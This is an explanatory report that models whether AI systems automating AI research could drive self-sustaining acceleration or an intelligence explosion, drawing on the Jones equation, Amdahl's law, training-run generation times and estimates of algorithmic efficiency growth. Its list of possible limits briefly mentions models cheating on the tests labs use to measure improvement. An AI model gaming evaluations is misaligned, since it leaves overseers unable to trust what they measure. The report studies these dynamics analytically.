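# Is AI progress limited from outside, or can it sustain itself? How to judge whether automated AI research has closed its own loop

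## The question, the terms and the two positions

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the science and engineering that improves AI systems. It is already routine at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic, one of these labs, reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

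The labs have also been hiring and buying chips quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that frontier labs' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. More people and chips would have produced a good deal of progress anyway, so fast progress under those conditions is weak evidence about what AI contributes to its own development. The question is clearer for an imagined lab that stops hiring and adding chips today but leaves everything else running. Its AI systems go on doing research, and each improved system takes over that work from the last. Does progress then slow, hold steady or speed up?

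If AI progress slows, it is still limited by external constraints, which are limits set by inputs that AI research does not produce for itself, such as chips, power, trustworthy measurement or human effort. If progress speeds up, automated research has closed its own loop. No lab is likely to run this experiment, so we have to answer the question by estimating the parts.

### How a lab makes a better model

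Researchers improve AI models through a long series of small trials. They propose a change to a model's design, data or training method, test it on smaller models, and keep it if the results look good. Eventually they combine many such changes in one large training run, which can take three months or more. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop with lab staff and outside experts, divides the human work into two roles. Research scientists choose hypotheses, design experiments and decide who gets computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running and fix what breaks.

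AI labs use computing power, or compute, for several purposes. They use training compute to train the final model and experimental compute to test ideas. Experiments use much more compute than final training does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Inference compute runs finished models, both for customers and for research inside the lab.

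| Input | What a lab uses it for | Where AI now enters |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Choosing directions, designing experiments, writing and fixing code | Writes most code and runs many experiments; weaker at choosing directions |
| Experimental compute | Testing ideas before a full training run | AI agents launch and monitor tests, but every test still occupies chips |
| Training compute | Training the final model | Better methods cut the amount a given model needs |
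| Inference compute | Running finished models | Every automated researcher consumes it |
| Data | Text, examples and practice environments for the model to learn from | AI generates examples, filters text and builds environments |
| Evaluation | Finding out which changes helped | AI models grade the outputs of other models |

AI has automated engineering more than other parts of AI research. In mid-2025, one lab employee told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Use has grown since. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic says that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with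 only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

Automated AI research can't quickly produce more chips, because factories and data centres take years to build. A lab with fixed hardware improves mainly by raising algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Halving the compute needed doubles the efficiency. The argument about closed loops is therefore mostly about software.

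### Feedback, automation, acceleration, explosion

The weakest claim is that AI progress involves feedback, meaning that today's AI helps to build tomorrow's. Many technologies have this kind of feedback. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which engineers design with software that runs on earlier chips, and this has not led to runaway progress in chip design.

AI research is fully automated when AI can do every research task at least as well as people and at no higher cost. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lab could have such a system and still employ researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

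Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and compute. Suppose that a lab with fixed staff and chips takes 12 months to double its algorithmic efficiency. If the next two doublings take 15 and 19 months, the feedback loop is fading, even if AI does all the work. If they each take 12 months, progress is steady and exponential. If they take 11 and 10 months, progress is accelerating on its own. A fully automated lab could show any of these patterns, depending on whether the combined strength of its feedback loops is below, equal to or above one. The pattern can also change over time. Software that already gets 50% of the possible work out of a chip can only double its performance once more, so a burst of AI-driven gains in that area would end quickly.

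Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Doublings that take 12, 11 and 10 months don't speed up enough to qualify. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. This would happen if doublings took 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, because the infinite series adds up to 24 months. But if they took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by one, two, three, four), and so on, they would also speed up without limit, yet their total time would grow without bound, so capabilities would never reach infinity in finite time. A literal infinity is physically impossible in any case. A lab's record could confirm an explosion only in Chan and colleagues' looser sense, which is the sense that matters for the rest of this report.

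### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The idea that such a loop must lead to runaway improvement goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

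The definition implies that better machines can be built, but an explosion requires the further premise that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named this the proportionality thesis and called it the most crucial assumption in the argument. He also described how it could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still be better than its designer, as Good required, but the total improvement over infinitely many generations would be only about 21%.

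Sceptics have offered reasons to expect something of that kind. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) compares machine design with chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. If the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, growth is only slightly faster than linear. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad adds that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, while exponential hardware gains brought only linear gains in chess, Go and protein folding.

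This is good evidence against "unquestionably" but much weaker evidence that the loop will fade, because it concerns the gains from more hardware, while Good's loop depends on what better designers find. The evidence also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers conceded that if the argument succeeds for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. Tracing the full loop avoids this problem because the loop starts and ends with the pace of research. Better methods make a better AI, which may or may not find the next methods faster. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the loop is the same whatever scale one uses for the AI's capability.

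### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

Much of the public discussion uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but people mean incompatible things by it. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes an early use by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2007 applied it to an AI designed to understand and modify itself. In automated research at the labs, AI systems instead write code and run experiments that lead to a separate, later model. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, calls this the "easy" version. The post's "hard" version is an AI that rebuilds its own workings and keeps its memories and goals.

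Use of the phrase has spread further since the labs began publishing figures. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, lists Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk among those who apply it to any feedback at all. Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, requires a closed loop, bigger improvements from each model than from the one before, and no friction that makes progress level off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the phrase for an AI that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously.

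The confusion has practical effects. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic said it was already seeing. In June, Favaro and Clark, using the phrase in a stronger sense, wrote, "We are not there yet." Both statements can be true of Anthropic at the same time. Clark has since separated a "maximalist" sense, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the labs' own productivity. The technical literature is also inconsistent. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and concluded that terms like "self-refine" and "self-evolve" conflate fundamentally different ambitions. Cunningham and his co-authors stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, which seems right. Anyone who claims that it has begun should have to say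 whether they mean feedback, automation or acceleration.

### Two measures of capability

Claims about pace need a measure of progress, and two are common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score. Different models have taken different tests, so Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties together, roughly as an exam board might rank candidates who sat different papers. Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, the gap between two scores is meaningful but their ratio is not.

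METR's time horizon uses human working time as its unit. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in skilled-human time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. A horizon of two hours does not mean the model works for two hours, or that it can do every job that takes a person two hours.

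We can't answer the question about the lab that stops growing from either number. A score can rise because AI improved the training methods or because the lab bought more chips, and the score alone doesn't show which. Both numbers also come from tasks that someone could specify and grade. Toner and colleagues warn that tests drastically under-represent "messy" work, where the goal is vague, the context is large or other people are involved, and a lot of research is like that.

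### Where the two positions part

People who expect outside limits to keep constraining AI progress can still accept that AI will do more and more of the work. Lambert, for example, expects models to become central to their own development, but he also expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Toner and colleagues describe two ways AI could take on more of the work while progress stays limited. The first follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. Under this rule, the parts of a process that nobody can speed up eventually limit the speed of the whole. If AI made 80% of research work instantaneous and left the rest at human speed, research would go five times faster and then stop accelerating. The second is that researchers keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

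Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, make the fullest case that automated research could outrun such limits. They estimate that once AI does expert-level research for about what today's systems cost to run, one developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the labs now employ. Software improvements can also feed back into research almost immediately. They claim only that an explosion is possible, call the evidence mixed, and say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would trigger one. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a rough calculation, in which today's loops are too weak to sustain acceleration but are getting stronger.

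The published positions are closer to each other than the slogans are. They differ mostly over how much improvement is left to find and what finding it will take. Dean Ball illustrates the range in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He starts from a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human-driven research yields efficiency gains of something like 400% a year. If easy gains remain undiscovered, ten times the researchers might raise that to 4,000%. If people were already finding most of the practical gains, automation might bring 800%, or only 480%. These figures are illustrations, and Ball thinks 4,000% is unlikely.

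Watching overall progress may not settle the question soon, because workshop participants on each side could explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side saw a sign of limited intelligence, while the other blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. This is a reason to examine the possible limits one at a time.

The answer matters for competition between labs. An outside limit such as chip supply applies to every lab, and a rival that obtains chips can keep up. But if AI progress can sustain itself, the lab with the best system also has the best AI researcher for building the next one. It can use that system internally before anyone outside has access, which compounds its advantage.

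Any of these could keep the loop from closing:

- Improvements get harder to find, so each one costs more research effort than the last.
- Some of the work stays with people, most plausibly the choice of what to pursue.
- Experiments need more compute as the models they are meant to inform get larger.
- The supply of chips, electricity or money stops growing fast enough.
- Useful data run short outside fields such as mathematics and coding, where a model can check its own attempts.
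- Long training runs put a floor under generation time, the time from one AI system to the improved system that replaces it in research.
- Labs lose the ability to tell real improvements from apparent ones, for instance because models cheat on the tests.

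## When AI research by AI sustains itself

Two forces determine whether the imagined lab with fixed staff and chips speeds up or slows down. Better AI gives the lab more AI researchers and makes them more capable, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. Most of the recent work on automated AI research models these forces with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how ideas drive economic growth.

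### The Jones equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the equation as

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is the stock of ideas. For AI research it usually means algorithmic efficiency, and $\dot{A}$ is the amount by which efficiency rises in a given time. $L$ is research effort, and $\delta$ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The argument turns on the two exponents:

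- **λ** measures how strongly progress responds to more effort at any one time. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast, because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
- **β** measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose the lab never hires, so $L$ stays constant. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate, $\delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$, which falls as $A$ rises if $\beta$ is above zero. If $\beta$ is 1, the lab adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

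Steady exponential progress therefore needs growing research effort. The growth rate stays constant only if λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of efficiency, so efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort. If r is 1.2, a lab that expands its research effort by 10% a year can sustain 12% annual efficiency growth. An industry can progress smoothly for decades like this without closing any loop. Cunningham and colleagues say this is true of traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where stable growth has taken ever more research.

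A general way to tell the possible outcomes apart is to ask by what percentage the pace of discovery would change, once every effect had worked through, if the stock of ideas rose by 1% and every outside input stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this percentage the total elasticity.

| Total elasticity | What happens to the growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls as efficiency rises | Progress continues but fizzles out |
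| Exactly 1 | Stays constant | Steady exponential growth |
| Above 1 | Rises as efficiency rises | Self-sustaining acceleration |

The threshold is one because the growth rate is the pace of discovery divided by the stock. If the stock rises by 1% and the pace by only 0.8%, the growth rate falls. In the Jones equation with a fixed staff, the total elasticity is 1 − β, which is always below one, so human researchers alone can't produce a self-sustaining acceleration in this model.

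### What AI adds to the equation

AI gives efficiency a second route back to the pace of discovery. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, better efficiency raises AI capability, and more capable AI then speeds up the search for further efficiency. To find the total elasticity, we multiply the elasticities along each path and add up the paths:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

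Each $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of its first subscript with respect to its second, and $C$ is capability. The first term is the effect described in Jones, in which past ideas make new ones harder or easier to find, and the product is the effect that runs through AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.9%. Multiplying these gives the AI path a strength of 0.72. If the old path contributes 0.1, the total is 0.82 and progress slows down, even though AI is helping throughout. If a 1% gain in capability instead raised the pace of discovery by 1.2%, the total would be 1.06 and progress would accelerate. Revenue that buys more chips would add further paths, but the test leaves them out because it holds chips fixed.

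Full automation makes the condition much simpler. Suppose AI supplies all the research effort. With a fixed stock of compute, a lab that doubles the efficiency of its AI can run twice as many automated researchers, so $L$ rises in proportion to $A$. Substituting this into the Jones equation gives

$$\dot{A} \propto A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

The total elasticity is now 1 + λ − β, which exceeds one when λ > β, or equivalently when r = λ/β > 1. A 1% increase in efficiency adds 1% more researchers, and their extra effort can sustain an r% increase in efficiency. If r is above one, this increase is larger than the original 1%.

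Chan and colleagues derive this condition for two kinds of progress. Their argument is more secure for reductions in the compute needed to run AI, because a lab can then run proportionally more copies. Reducing the compute needed for training gives the lab a better system instead of more systems. To reach the same condition, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to those gains, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption could overstate the value of capability gains, or understate it if even a huge number of mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one.

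Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. That evidence consists of estimates of r, which are too uncertain to show whether r is above or below one.

### The condition before full automation

No lab has fully automated its research, so we can't use r > 1 alone to judge whether today's loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues rewrite their condition so that it also covers partial automation. In this version, r multiplied by the response of research effort to AI capability and by the response of capability to efficiency must exceed one.

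They then express the condition in ECI points. They take r to be roughly 1, and their estimate of the last term implies that doubling efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. To meet the condition, those 4.5 points would have to double the lab's research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these rough figures, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

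Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a partly automated lab. In the model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work a given stock of chips produces on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. If only efficiency improves, the lab has a vast automated workforce but is held up by the tasks that people still do. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more and more tasks, so less work gets done on each.

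In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require full automation. The human share of tasks never reaches zero, but it has to shrink quickly enough. How quickly depends on how well abundant work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. Under Amdahl's law, automating 80% of research caps the speed-up at 5 times. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, which, given unlimited automated labour, puts the cap at about 62 times for 80% automation and about 370 times for 90%.

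Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed one. He estimates from recent data that the capability return is 3.45 and the efficiency return is 1.07, but both ranges of uncertainty extend well below one. Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations, which draw each input from its range. The model covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour. It leaves out experimental and training compute, and a shortage of either could stop an acceleration that the model allows.

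### From a 4.5-month doubling to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues work out how quickly a fully automated lab could accelerate. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate of efficiency, $A$, is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, or $A^{0.39}$. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling time at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency.

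| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Efficiency at the end | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 times | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 times | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 times | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 times | 11.4 times |

The growth rate passes ten times its starting value during the ninth doubling, after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. That would be an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. Most of the acceleration comes in the last few months.

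The example assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, that λ and β never change, and that the lab never runs short of data or of compute for experiments. It also assumes that every improvement makes the automated researchers better without any wait for training. Chan and colleagues say that they ignore compute and data bottlenecks. They also note that economists have checked equations of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the table.

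The value of λ is also somewhat suspect. Ord and Tadepalli both state the equation with λ no higher than one, because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, β would be about 0.72, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months, roughly half a year later than with a λ of 1.40. So r determines whether the loop accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β.

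### Why an acceleration can stop

Elasticities can fall as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model development more than others, causing "growth spurts", periods of faster progress that end when further gains in the easier parts no longer speed up development as a whole.

Suppose a training run has two necessary processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold gain in that process cuts total compute to 55% of what it was, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. A hundredfold gain raises overall efficiency just under twofold, and no larger gain can raise it more than twofold. At the start, a 1% improvement in the process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but after the tenfold gain, another 1% adds only 0.09%. The AI path can therefore be strong enough to sustain acceleration at first and then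 fade, even though the AI remains just as good at its part of the work.

A low limit on further improvement has the same effect. For example, software that already gets half the possible work out of a chip can at most double its efficiency. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

We should expect the early gains where results are easy to check. A lab can quickly tell whether a change makes a finished model run faster, but testing whether a new model architecture is better takes far more time and computing power. A burst of progress in making models faster is therefore weak evidence about progress in finding better architectures.

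Acceleration could also be limited to a few kinds of work, because the loop requires only the skills that help AI improve algorithms. A lab's models might improve quickly at those skills and at other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, but slowly at work with no clear measure of success. Algorithmic efficiency would then be accelerating on its own with little effect on the wider economy.

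*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from the mathematics of delayed feedback. Its "recursive reproduction number" is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. Under full automation with constant exponents, this number equals λ/β, the same r as before. Burtsev then assumes that difficulty rises without limit as a line of research approaches its frontier. In that case, the reproduction number must eventually drop below one unless a new architecture or scientific advance moves the frontier outward.

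In his model, a lab's record can also mislead. More chips or staff speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a lab can advance very fast with a loop that is too weak to sustain itself. Conversely, a loop that has just crossed the threshold amplifies gains so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress. The loop can also span companies. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own feedback, and ideas passing between them add 0.4 in each direction. Neither lab can sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

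### Generation time and the vertical asymptote

If the worked example continues past the ninth doubling, the infinitely many remaining doublings all fit into about another month and a half, and efficiency becomes infinite about 19 months after the start. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. He objects that the equation makes such growth look easier to reach than it is, because it leaves out the time that each turn of the loop takes.

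He starts from the general form

$$\dot{A} = kA^{p}$$

Under full automation, $p$ is 1 + λ − β. Ord calls this exponent r, but it is written $p$ here to distinguish it from λ/β. Both quantities cross one when λ equals β. With Chan and colleagues' values, both are about 1.39, but only because β is close to one.

In this equation, any $p$ above one leads to a vertical asymptote, but Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without blowing up in this way. If $\dot{A}$ equals $A \log A$, for instance, growth eventually outruns every exponential, yet $A$ stays finite on every date. Among smooth equations this case is rare, lying in a narrow zone between exponential growth and blow-up. It becomes the normal case once we account for generation time, the length of one turn of the loop.

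If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each one adds a finite amount, however large, so capability is still finite at the end of the year. The same holds if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. A vertical asymptote needs infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. Halving the generation time each time is quick enough, but shrinking it to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its original length is not.

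Short doubling times are not enough for growth to reach an asymptote. A lab could get two doublings from one generation, four from the next and eight from the one after, with each generation still taking three months. Its doubling time would shrink towards zero and its growth would be much faster than exponential, but it would never reach an asymptote. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This pattern can continue forever without a blow-up, though readers of the economic literature might take it for the start of one.

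### Three-month training runs

The time it takes to train each generation of AI matters well before efficiency would reach infinity, because a large training run can last three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the last four doublings of efficiency take 3.2 months in total, so efficiency would rise sixteenfold in about the time it takes to train one model. The AI researchers responsible for the final doublings would therefore need to incorporate discoveries made too late for their own training run.

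If the lab in the example replaces its automated researchers only once every three months, with the same λ and β, efficiency takes about 27 months to rise 512-fold, compared with 17 in the original. Progress still accelerates, with efficiency rising 1.4-fold in the first generation and 3.5-fold in the ninth. This version understates the delay because it assumes each new system benefits from everything discovered up to the day it starts work. A real training run would miss most of what the lab found after the run began.

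Burtsev's model gives the same kind of limit. For a fixed delay, the effect of a small improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.39 and a three-month cycle, growth is at most 39% every three months. Adding researchers brings the lab closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or a stronger loop can take the lab past it.

A lab could shorten the cycle by using its efficiency gains to train models faster. A method that halves the compute needed for training lets the lab train an equally good model in half the time, but the lab gives up the better model that a full-length run would have produced. Ord expects there to be a limit to how short the cycle can get, because each kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time.

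A lab could also avoid long training runs by relying on post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training of the same model as a possible workaround, but say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord's argument gives a reason to doubt that it can go far. The loops that feed into AI progress take decades for a new generation of chip-making machines, months for a better main training run, and seconds for changes to a model's scaffold (the software that manages its tools and instructions). The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might improve somewhat, but Ord thinks it very unlikely to take off while the underlying model stays the same.

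Post-training changes the model's weights, which a scaffold does not, so it probably has more room to improve. But if the main training run fixes part of what a model can do, post-training alone would produce a growth spurt of the kind Cunningham and colleagues describe, and acceleration would then pause until the next full run.

Ord finds it plausible that progress will start out exponential at the speed of human research, grow faster than exponentially while AI shortens the generation time, then settle into a much steeper exponential once the generation time reaches its minimum. Eventually it would level off as capability approaches some ceiling. The middle of that sequence could still be an intelligence explosion, in the sense that years of progress would take months. Even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year. Ord's objection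 therefore counts against the vertical asymptote, and against timetables that ignore training time, much more than against very fast progress.

It also limits what we can infer from the loop condition. Whether there is a vertical asymptote depends on how the loop behaves over the whole range of capability, so a total elasticity above one today is evidence for an asymptote but can't confirm it, and a value below one can't rule it out. Ord suggests tracking how the elasticity is changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He also proposes that frontier labs report their current generation times.

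### Limits on parallel research

The worked example also assumes that the lab can make good use of all its new researchers. The automated workforce grows 512-fold in 17 months, and because λ is constant, the last doubling speeds up progress by as large a factor as the first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. A second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds little, whereas a second identical factory doubles the output of goods. Extra researchers help only if the lab can split the work into different useful pieces, carry them out at the same time and put the results together.

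Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably over several rounds. Yet the standard equation implies that a large enough team could do it in that time.

He sees two such limits in AI research. The first is that experiments have serial depth, meaning some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips make each one finish sooner. The second is that researchers need to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can come up with different plans, learn from each other's results and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions.

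New copies of an AI model can start with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of the same model also share its biases, and he suggests that Einstein and Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

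He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them together. What happens after full automation then depends on how fast the second of these improves:

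| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to AI progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the automated workforce grows | It accelerates as the standard model predicts |
| More slowly than the workforce, but faster than AI technology itself | It still explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth | It gets faster but doesn't keep accelerating |

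This weakens the r > 1 test only when r is above one, since a loop with fixed outside inputs still fades in Trammell's model when r is below one. With r above one, the loop may or may not accelerate, because historical estimates of r come from a time when labs were short of researchers, not of ways to use them. Automated researchers could also get smarter, which would make the limit on their numbers matter less.

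Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how far AI research can run in parallel, but an experiment could measure it. A lab could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. The results would show how large a group can get before its agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

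## How fast software improves and how much harder it gets

Researchers can't observe r directly, so they infer it by comparing how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. Both growth rates are hard to measure, and some of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs or better data rather than better algorithms.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

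For this purpose research effort, $R$, has to cover everything that goes into research: human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments. Taking logarithms of the growth rate in the Jones equation, $g_A$, and following the change over time gives

$$\frac{d\log g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$$

where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. On a steady path $g_A$ is constant, so the left-hand side is zero and

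$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

These are continuous growth rates, so something that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, r is 2.30 divided by 1.10, or about 2.1.

The formula fails when growth isn't steady. Suppose r is 1, effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, and the lab then doubles the growth rate of its effort, so that effort grows ninefold a year. Efficiency growth takes time to respond, so the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth drops to 0.5 at first, although improvements are no harder to find than before. It returns to 1 only as efficiency growth catches up. Cunningham and colleagues think past progress was smooth enough for the formula to be a reasonable benchmark, but they don't expect it to hold if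 AI disrupts the labs' steady growth. Something like this may be happening now. They read OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute going to coding inference as a sign that effort is growing much faster than it used to.

To measure effort, Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. They reason that a lab trying to get the most for its money will spend more on whichever input helps most, so spending shares show how much each input contributes. Staff and chips have both grown roughly threefold a year, so the weights hardly matter for those two. They found no public data on the remaining input, the compute that labs spend on running AI researchers.

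### Three times a year, or ten?

Most estimates of efficiency growth start from a list of models with their release dates, training compute and test results. Researchers can pick one level of capability and measure how the compute needed to reach it has fallen. They can also fit a statistical model relating compute, date and capability across the whole list.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho (2026), collects the estimates. The oldest in common use comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only pretraining, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of text. Three later estimates include some of the gains from post-training. They come from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (2025); *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025), the paper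 by Ho, Denain and colleagues on which the ECI is based; and an analysis by Scher (2025). The last row of the table is Ho's best guess for all training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 3 times | 2 to 40 times (95%) |
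| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2 to 50 times (95%, across model families) |
| Scher (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 20 times | 2 to 200 times (80%) |
| Ho (2026) | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 times (80%) |

Cunningham and colleagues cite the second estimate as 3.5 times a year and say it covers the whole process. The third estimate corresponds to the 4.5-month doubling time in Chan and colleagues' worked example.

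The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Labs often don't disclose training compute, and tests become too easy before they can show a long trend. Tracking the compute needed to reach a single capability level can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving recurred every month, it would compound to about 244 million-fold a year.

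Statistical models avoid that problem but need stronger assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that every lab had equally good software on any given date, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. None of the estimates fully captures post-training, because there is too little public data on how much compute it uses.

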